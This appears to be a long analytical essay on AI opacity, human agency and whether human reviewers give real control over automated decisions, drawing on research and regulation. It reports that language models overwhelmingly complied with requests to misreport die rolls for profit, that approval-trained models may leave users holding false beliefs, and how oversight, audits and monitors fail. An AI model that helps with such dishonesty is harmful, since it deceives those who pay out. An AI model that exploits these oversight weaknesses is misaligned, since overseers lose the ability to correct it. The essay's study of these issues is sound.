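*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. On that view, it might be acceptable for a tax authority to use an opaque system to choose whom to audit, but it would not be acceptable to calculate tax bills that way, because people could not contest what they owe.

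Danaher does not recommend scrapping such systems. They can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss, and they may be less biased than officials. He expects governments to keep adopting them for these benefits and to lose some human control as a result.

### Harari on machines that decide

In his 2024 book *Nexus*, Yuval Noah Harari, who called move 37 unfathomable, regards AI as an agent because it can make decisions and produce ideas itself, whereas printing presses and radios only spread ideas that people chose. He warns that people may become a powerless minority among such agents. For example, he describes a dictator who signs every order but only chooses between policies that an AI has proposed, which leaves the AI in control. Harari thinks democracies are less vulnerable to this because no single person or office decides everything.

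His example shows how people can lose agency while still making the final decision. Suppose a recruiter interviews the ten applicants whom a screening tool ranks highest out of 1,000. She chooses among the ten, but the tool has already rejected 990 people she will never hear of. She could regain some control by reading a random sample of the rejected applications, just as the dictator could ask someone else for proposals.

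One objection, made in a footnote in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, is that machines cannot "decide", "choose" or "act", and only "execute processes". The article gives no argument for this. If it is true, Harari is wrong to describe AI systems as agents, but the numbered argument still holds. When a network's output determines whether an applicant gets a loan, calling this a process rather than a decision gives her no more control over the result. The objection is still a useful reminder that the bank chose to let the output determine the result, and should answer for that choice.

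### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how humanity could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them productive and represented, but it would have much less reason to if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits.

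Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives the change. Suppose two lenders use equally good models, but one pays staff to check every decision, which adds £30 and two days to each loan. Borrowers will tend to choose the cheaper, faster lender, and the other will have to drop the checks or lose business, even though neither lender wants people to lose control. They expect the same pressure in most parts of society, and expect the parts to affect each other. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on influencing the laws that might have protected those workers.

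People might stay wealthy while losing influence over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people could not afford necessities.

Opacity plays only a small part in this argument. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee. But even if every decision came with a perfect explanation, workers whose labour nobody needed could not put pressure on anyone by going on strike. Making AI explainable would therefore not remove the threat to people's agency.

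The argument depends on whether AI will replace people in nearly all kinds of cognitive work. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60% for over a century despite repeated waves of automation. They think AI will be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the more complex ones. If people keep an advantage in enough kinds of work, they will keep much of their bargaining power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a good reason to doubt any timetable, but an interruption might only postpone the loss unless people used the time to prevent it.

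The evidence that AI use is growing is stronger than the evidence that machines are taking over decisions. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census figures showing that the share of companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August. Across all US businesses it was 22%. These figures count a company that uses a chatbot to draft emails the same as one that lets a model choose whom to hire, so they give only weak support to the fourth premise.

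### When handing over a decision adds to agency

People have always relied on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate gets a result she wanted and could not have achieved herself. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars have lost a skill without being disempowered. In both cases the person chooses the goal, can usually tell whether she has reached it, and can turn to someone or something else if she hasn't.

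A thermostat automates the decision of when to heat a room. The occupant of a flat can set it to 20°C without knowing how it works, notice if the room is cold, and switch the heating on herself. But if her landlord controls the thermostat from another building, she has no agency over the temperature, even if she understands the device perfectly.

People can rely on checking a thermostat's result because a cold room does little harm before someone notices. Pilots using an autopilot choose the destination, watch the instruments and can disconnect it, but near the ground they may have only seconds to correct a mistake. The Boeing 737 Max had software, separate from the autopilot, that pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals before the 2018 crash, so the crew could see the nose dropping but didn't know why. When there is so little time to correct a mistake,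 people need to understand or predict what a system will do.

A chess player who copies an engine's moves has formal control, because she can reject any of them. But the engine plays far better than she does, so she can't tell which ones to reject. She wins more games, but the engine chooses how they are played. This works well if she only wants to win, but not if she wants to play chess, which requires choosing the moves herself. The same is true of other choices that people value making themselves, such as how to vote or whom to marry. A player can also use an engine to increase her agency, by studying its moves after the game and then playing without it.

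A benefits office is different because the claimant didn't choose the goal and can't go elsewhere. She never decided her own claim, but she could persuade a caseworker that the file was wrong. If the office replaces him with automated letters, as happened in Indiana, she loses that ability and he loses his discretion. The minister may gain control, since software can apply a new policy in every office on the same day. Even a simple system can take agency from claimants, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with just a division by 26. Automation could also give a claimant more agency, for instance if it let her correct her file online and see at once how working two more hours a week would change her payment.

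The third premise is therefore too general. An opaque system rarely prevents everybody from checking its decisions. A bank can rerun its model, and a regulator with the records can compare refusal rates between neighbourhoods. The applicant usually can't check because she has neither the model nor the records.

### Who gains from opacity?

If a bank can test its model and applicants can't, some of the agency that applicants lose may pass to the bank. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, analyse this using the economic idea of a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own. For example, a homeowner can't watch everything a builder does, so the builder may save money on work that nobody will see. Cofone and Strandburg treat the organisations that design and use decision-making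 systems as agents of the public, to varying degrees. Such an organisation may keep its system secret to hide choices that benefit it but harm the public.

The usual reasons given for secrecy are that people would game the system and competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these dangers can be real, but they don't think regulators should take a company's word for it. They define gaming narrowly, as behaviour that gets people results they don't deserve. An applicant who pays off a debt because she knows it counts against her isn't gaming the system, because she is improving her eligibility.

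Cofone and Strandburg suggest starting with error rates, which a company can publish without helping cheats or competitors. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 200 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, but wrongly accepts only 20 of every 1,000 who would not. This may suit the bank, if it loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan, but it may not suit the public. Under their proposal, a strong imbalance like this, or a large difference between social groups, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. Without a good justification, the bank might have to reveal more, perhaps to a regulator but not to its competitors.

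This plan would be hard to carry out in lending, for example, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would have to estimate how many it refused wrongly, or lend to a random few whom it would normally refuse. A bank that makes its own estimate has a motive to keep it low.

Danaher considers the objection that the real threat comes from the people behind the algorithms, and he finds it no comfort. Rule by a technical elite would also lack legitimacy, and the systems may become too complex even for that elite. Both problems can occur together, since a bank's managers may not know why their network refuses particular people, yet they still collect the profits and decide whether to keep using it. Companies say little about this in public. Saeri and colleagues examined documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and found that almost none acknowledged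 the risk that AI will concentrate power in those who control it. (A company may of course discuss a risk internally without publishing anything about it.)

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. An engineer who writes a machine's rules meets this condition. But if the machine changes its own rules as it learns, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, and the machine can't be held responsible either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

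Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there is no responsibility gap. In their view, some harms are nobody's fault, and when somebody is at fault, it is indirectly, for building or permitting a machine that was too risky. Kiener has argued that there is too much responsibility rather than too little, because so many people contribute to an AI system's behaviour. On his view, the difficulty is dealing with all of them, for instance when a bank, its software vendor and the vendor's own suppliers blame each other.

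Hindriks and Veluwenkamp seem right about most decisions at a bank. The bank can estimate how many refusals will be mistakes, even though it can't predict which ones. If tests suggest that 2% of its decisions are wrongful refusals, it should expect about 1,000 of them among 50,000 applications, and it can't claim to be surprised when a wrongly refused applicant complains. Matthias's argument is more convincing when a machine causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect and careful testing did not reveal.

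Even then, the law can make a company pay for harm without proof of fault, as many legal systems do with the owners of dangerous animals. This compensates the victim and gives the company a reason to be careful, but it restores someone's agency only if the company that pays can also correct the system.

### Using a machine to avoid saying "lie"

Some people may delegate to a machine because it blurs their responsibility. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game. Participants privately saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and they did this ten times. Each report earned them as many cents as the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

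| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

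Köbis and colleagues think cheating rose because the last two methods let people get dishonest reports without spelling out the lie. In a second study, where people could choose whether to delegate, those who did behaved much the same way.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. Some participants may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise, or not as lying. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead of these categories, and the drop from 95% to 75% does not depend on the dial.

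In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine assistants. They asked for some cheating about a quarter of the time, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines for more of it. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the humans refused, although they would have earned more by complying, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' cheating, usually without eliminating it. The four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

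The participants who delegated kept their agency, since they got the dishonest reports they wanted, but delegating removed the chance that somebody would refuse. A manager who wants staff to reject valid benefit claims has to find caseworkers willing to do it, and some will object or tell a journalist, whereas software may simply reject the claims. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' point that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's cooperation.

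Other experiments suggest that delegation does not generally make people behave worse. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants often let a language model decide for them when the other person couldn't tell, but this did not reduce payoffs. People were also no less generous toward someone who had chosen to delegate a decision to the model than toward someone whose decision the model had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation improved behavior in a game about avoiding a shared loss. The effect apparently depends on the task, and the die-roll game gave people an unusually direct reason to cheat.

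### Handing over personal judgment

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition is broader than a loss of agency, because a person with a false belief can still decide for herself.

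Someone's real values are rarely clear from a conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One language model removed irrelevant conversations, such as technical questions, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic reports severe potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

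Signs of actual harm were rarer. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in about 1 in 5,600 they appeared to have taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret a message will not tell the chatbot.

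The ratings are uncertain, though. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. False alarms also matter more when severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for distorted beliefs (an invented figure), these errors would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases it reported. The study also covers only one company's product, and it examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over time.

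In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Possible causes include changes in Claude's behaviour, in the kinds of people who leave ratings, and in what they are willing to discuss.

Users gave these conversations more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training models to win approval could therefore make them more disempowering. To test this, Sharma and colleagues took a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering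 replies. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it.

Anthropic emphasises that the users were not passive victims of manipulation. They asked Claude what to do or write, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. Opacity did not stop them from reading and changing a message Claude had drafted before sending it, and an explanation of how Claude had produced the message would not have told them whether it said what they wanted to say.

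## Does a human reviewer restore control?

The people who read Claude's drafts before sending them were reviewers. Lawmakers require a similar check, called human oversight, when a system makes decisions about others. A person must be able to review, change or stop those decisions. At a bank, a loan officer might have to approve every refusal that a model recommends. This gives her formal control, but it helps applicants only if she can tell a wrong refusal from a right one.

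### What Article 14 asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable reviewers to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive the two-person rule for police and border authorities.

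The design must also help reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should have led them to reject it. But a loan officer with 400 files to approve in a day may be aware of the bias and still have no time to check each recommendation against other evidence. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers and neglecting how design and context cause the bias.

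Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so it is unclear how anyone would show that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the officer has a button for overruling the model, but it would take an experiment to show whether she presses it in the right cases. Regulators have some time to choose, because the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules also covers Article 14. For AI in regulated products, the delay lasts until August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

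### A reviewer who makes things worse

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong (all the figures in this example are invented). A reviewer catches 30 of the errors but also overrules 45 of the 900 correct decisions. She leaves 70 errors in place and adds 45 of her own, so 115 decisions are now wrong instead of 100. In general,

errors after review = E × (1 − c) + (N − E) × f

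where N is the number of cases and E is the number the system gets wrong. The reviewer catches a share c of the errors, here 30%, and overrules a share f of the correct decisions, here 5%. The table shows what happens if she reviews other systems equally well.

| System's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she catches | Correct decisions she overrules | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90 | 35 | 245 |
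| 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 |

At these rates, the reviewer reduces the number of errors only if the system gets more than about 143 cases in 1,000 wrong. An accurate system makes many correct decisions, so overruling even 5% of them can add more errors than she corrects. A reviewer who reduced errors when the agency's system was poor may therefore increase them after the agency improves it.

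This count treats all errors as equally bad. If the 30 errors she corrected were wrongful refusals of benefits, and the 45 she caused were payments to people who didn't qualify, the agency could reasonably prefer 115 errors to 100. It could also send her only the refusals, so she could never turn a correct approval into a wrongful refusal.

### How well do people review machines?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) compared what 41 policies require of reviewers with the evidence on how people behave. He concluded that people can't reliably provide this oversight.

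Automation bias leads to two types of mistake. People fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, people with a very reliable but imperfect aid monitored the instruments less well than people without one. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

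Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

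People also reject good advice. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and Green cites evidence that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's results on bail also suggest that judges reject good advice.

Green mentions one clear exception, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect and abuse use a risk score. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the score's errors. These workers also knew what the caller had told them. A reviewer probably does best when she has relevant information that the system lacks. A loan officer who interviews an applicant may learn that a missed payment on his record belongs to a stranger, but an officer who sees only the model's inputs has much less to add.

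### Are people and AI better together?

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments in which people and AI systems work together on a task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If people working alone averaged 70 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, those with AI would average about 75.

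In the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI system alone, the combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same team, found the same pattern in 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. There, combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than the better of the two by 0.23. So, at least in the published experiments, combinations with newer AI still do worse than the better of the two alone.

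These averages suggest that when a bank's model is more accurate than its officers, adding an officer's judgment will tend to lower accuracy. But results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages can't show that this will happen at a particular bank. The tasks also included much more than checking decisions. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, while the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

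Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work. This is only a correlation, but it suggests an alternative to giving the officer a veto. She could check the payslips and talk to the applicant, and the model could then score the corrected file.

### Do explanations help the reviewer?

Explaining an AI system's advice may not help reviewers spot its errors, although policymakers often hope it will. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

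An explanation can have this effect even if it is false. Green cites an experiment in which people trusted a system more when it gave explanations that had no basis in how it worked. He also cites Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people were worse at detecting and correcting a model's errors when they could see how the model worked. This finding counts against Rudin's case for interpretable models, though such models can still help an auditor who has more time or an applicant who wants to dispute a rule.

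Vaccaro and colleagues, however, found larger gains over people alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations. The two results are compatible. If a system is right 90% of the time and people are right 70% of the time, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will probably raise their average score, but it will also make them miss more of the system's errors, which a reviewer is there to catch.

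Explanations seem to reduce blind acceptance when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that when a maze was hard to solve unaided, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer if the explanation made it easy to check. "Three missed payments, in March, April and May" would help the loan officer in this way, because she can look up the payments and ask whose they were. She can't tell from a list of SHAP values whether the refusal was right.

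Making people think first can also help. In an experiment reported by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021, participants chose ingredient substitutions to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI system's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got the suggestion and an explanation at once, but they still followed some. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. A bank that lets its officers choose their own software may therefore get the version that makes them least careful.

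### Does relying on AI erode skill?

A reviewer also needs to stay good at the work she checks, and people who leave that work to a machine get less practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced a system for spotting polyps. After introducing it, the centres used the system on some days and not on others.

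The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, so the drop could have another cause. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

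Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Either the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill or attention, or there were fewer adenomas to find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. A later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose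 from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but there was no clear change from the first period to the last once the analysis accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a real loss, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, close to the Polish one. A bank or hospital therefore can't assume that its reviewers will keep their skills, although nobody has shown that they will lose them.

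### Control without a reviewer, and blame without control

If a person can sign every decision and still lack control, we need another account of control. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed one in 2018, with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. They argued that people have meaningful control over a system only if it meets two conditions.

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
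- **Tracing:** for whatever the system does, at least one person involved in designing or using it understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for them.

Suppose a bank has decided that payments missed during an illness should not count against applicants. If its model refuses people because of such payments, the system fails the tracking condition, even if an officer signs each refusal. If the officer doesn't understand what the model can get wrong, and the people who do understand don't regard its refusals as their responsibility, the system also fails the tracing condition. But an automatic system could meet both conditions without anyone approving individual decisions.

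This account correctly focuses on the whole arrangement rather than the signature. It is harder to apply when people disagree about which reasons matter, since a model could track the bank's interest in profit perfectly and ignore the applicant's reasons. Opacity also makes tracking hard to check. The bank can change the reason for a missed payment in many test files and see whether the decision changes, but this covers only the cases it tries.

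A reviewer without control over a decision can still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor an automated system. The driver was partly at fault, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

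### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security. An agency that could not defend using an inaccurate system without a reviewer may get approval by adding one. If the system then harms someone, frontline staff take the blame instead of the managers who chose it.

Some rules give organisations a reason to add token review. The GDPR, for example, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may try to avoid the restriction by adding someone who approves whatever the system recommends. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed this loophole for scores that lenders merely follow. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

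Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in Eric Loomis's case. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld his sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so there is no point in using one that may only inform sentences judges would have given anyway.

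Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm if it doesn't trust the algorithm without frequent overrides, or if the algorithm leaves out something essential to the decision. The second condition is too strict when the missing information can't go into a model in advance, such as a claimant's explanation to a caseworker for missing an appointment. His main proposal doesn't depend on this point. Before using an algorithm for serious decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and make both available for public review and approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, the only party that can run the necessary tests.

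### Testing the reviewers

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, offers a more constructive answer. He wants government to be "scrutable", meaning that courts, legislators and the public can understand what it does and who is responsible. He accepts that officials tend to defer to algorithms, and proposes ways to detect and discourage this:

- Agencies should audit reviewers' responses at random, and look for people who approve recommendations faster than they could possibly check them.
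- They should monitor how often each reviewer overrules the system. Someone who never does so, or seems to do so at random, is probably not exercising judgment.
- For the gravest decisions, reviewers should have to write out their own reasons instead of just clicking "approve" or "reject".

These measures would expose a reviewer who approves everything in a second or two, but they are less likely to detect one who works hard and introduces more errors than they correct. The reviewer in the invented example overruled 75 of 1,000 decisions, and that 7.5% rate could be taken as a sign of careful review. But 45 of those 75 decisions had been correct, and 115 errors remained after the review. A reviewer who overruled 75 real errors would have the same rate and leave only 25 errors.

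To tell these reviewers apart, an agency needs cases where it knows the right answer. It could plant wrong recommendations among the real ones, much as airport security services add images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. It should plant correct recommendations too, or it will miss reviewers who overrule too often. The tests have to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches 6 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 12% to 54%. The agency would therefore have to test each reviewer over a long period or pool results for the whole office. Where nobody can establish the right answer, as with a refused loan applicant who might have repaid, the agency can plant only errors that the file reveals, such as a wrong income.

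Written reasons may also fail to show independent judgment, because a reviewer can copy the system's explanation or sincerely invent one of her own, as the people in the photograph experiment did. Her reasons are better evidence if she writes them before she sees the recommendation. That takes about as long as deciding the case without the system, so an agency might require it only for the most serious cases and a random sample of the rest. The sample would give reviewers regular practice at deciding for themselves and show how often they disagree with the system when it can't influence them.

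If an agency finds that its reviewers add more errors than they remove, it can give them more time or better information, or limit them to the types of cases where they help. It might also find that applicants would be safer with no reviewer on routine cases and a well-staffed appeals office. Until it has tested whether its reviewers reduce errors, it shouldn't offer a reviewer's signature as evidence that a decision was sound.
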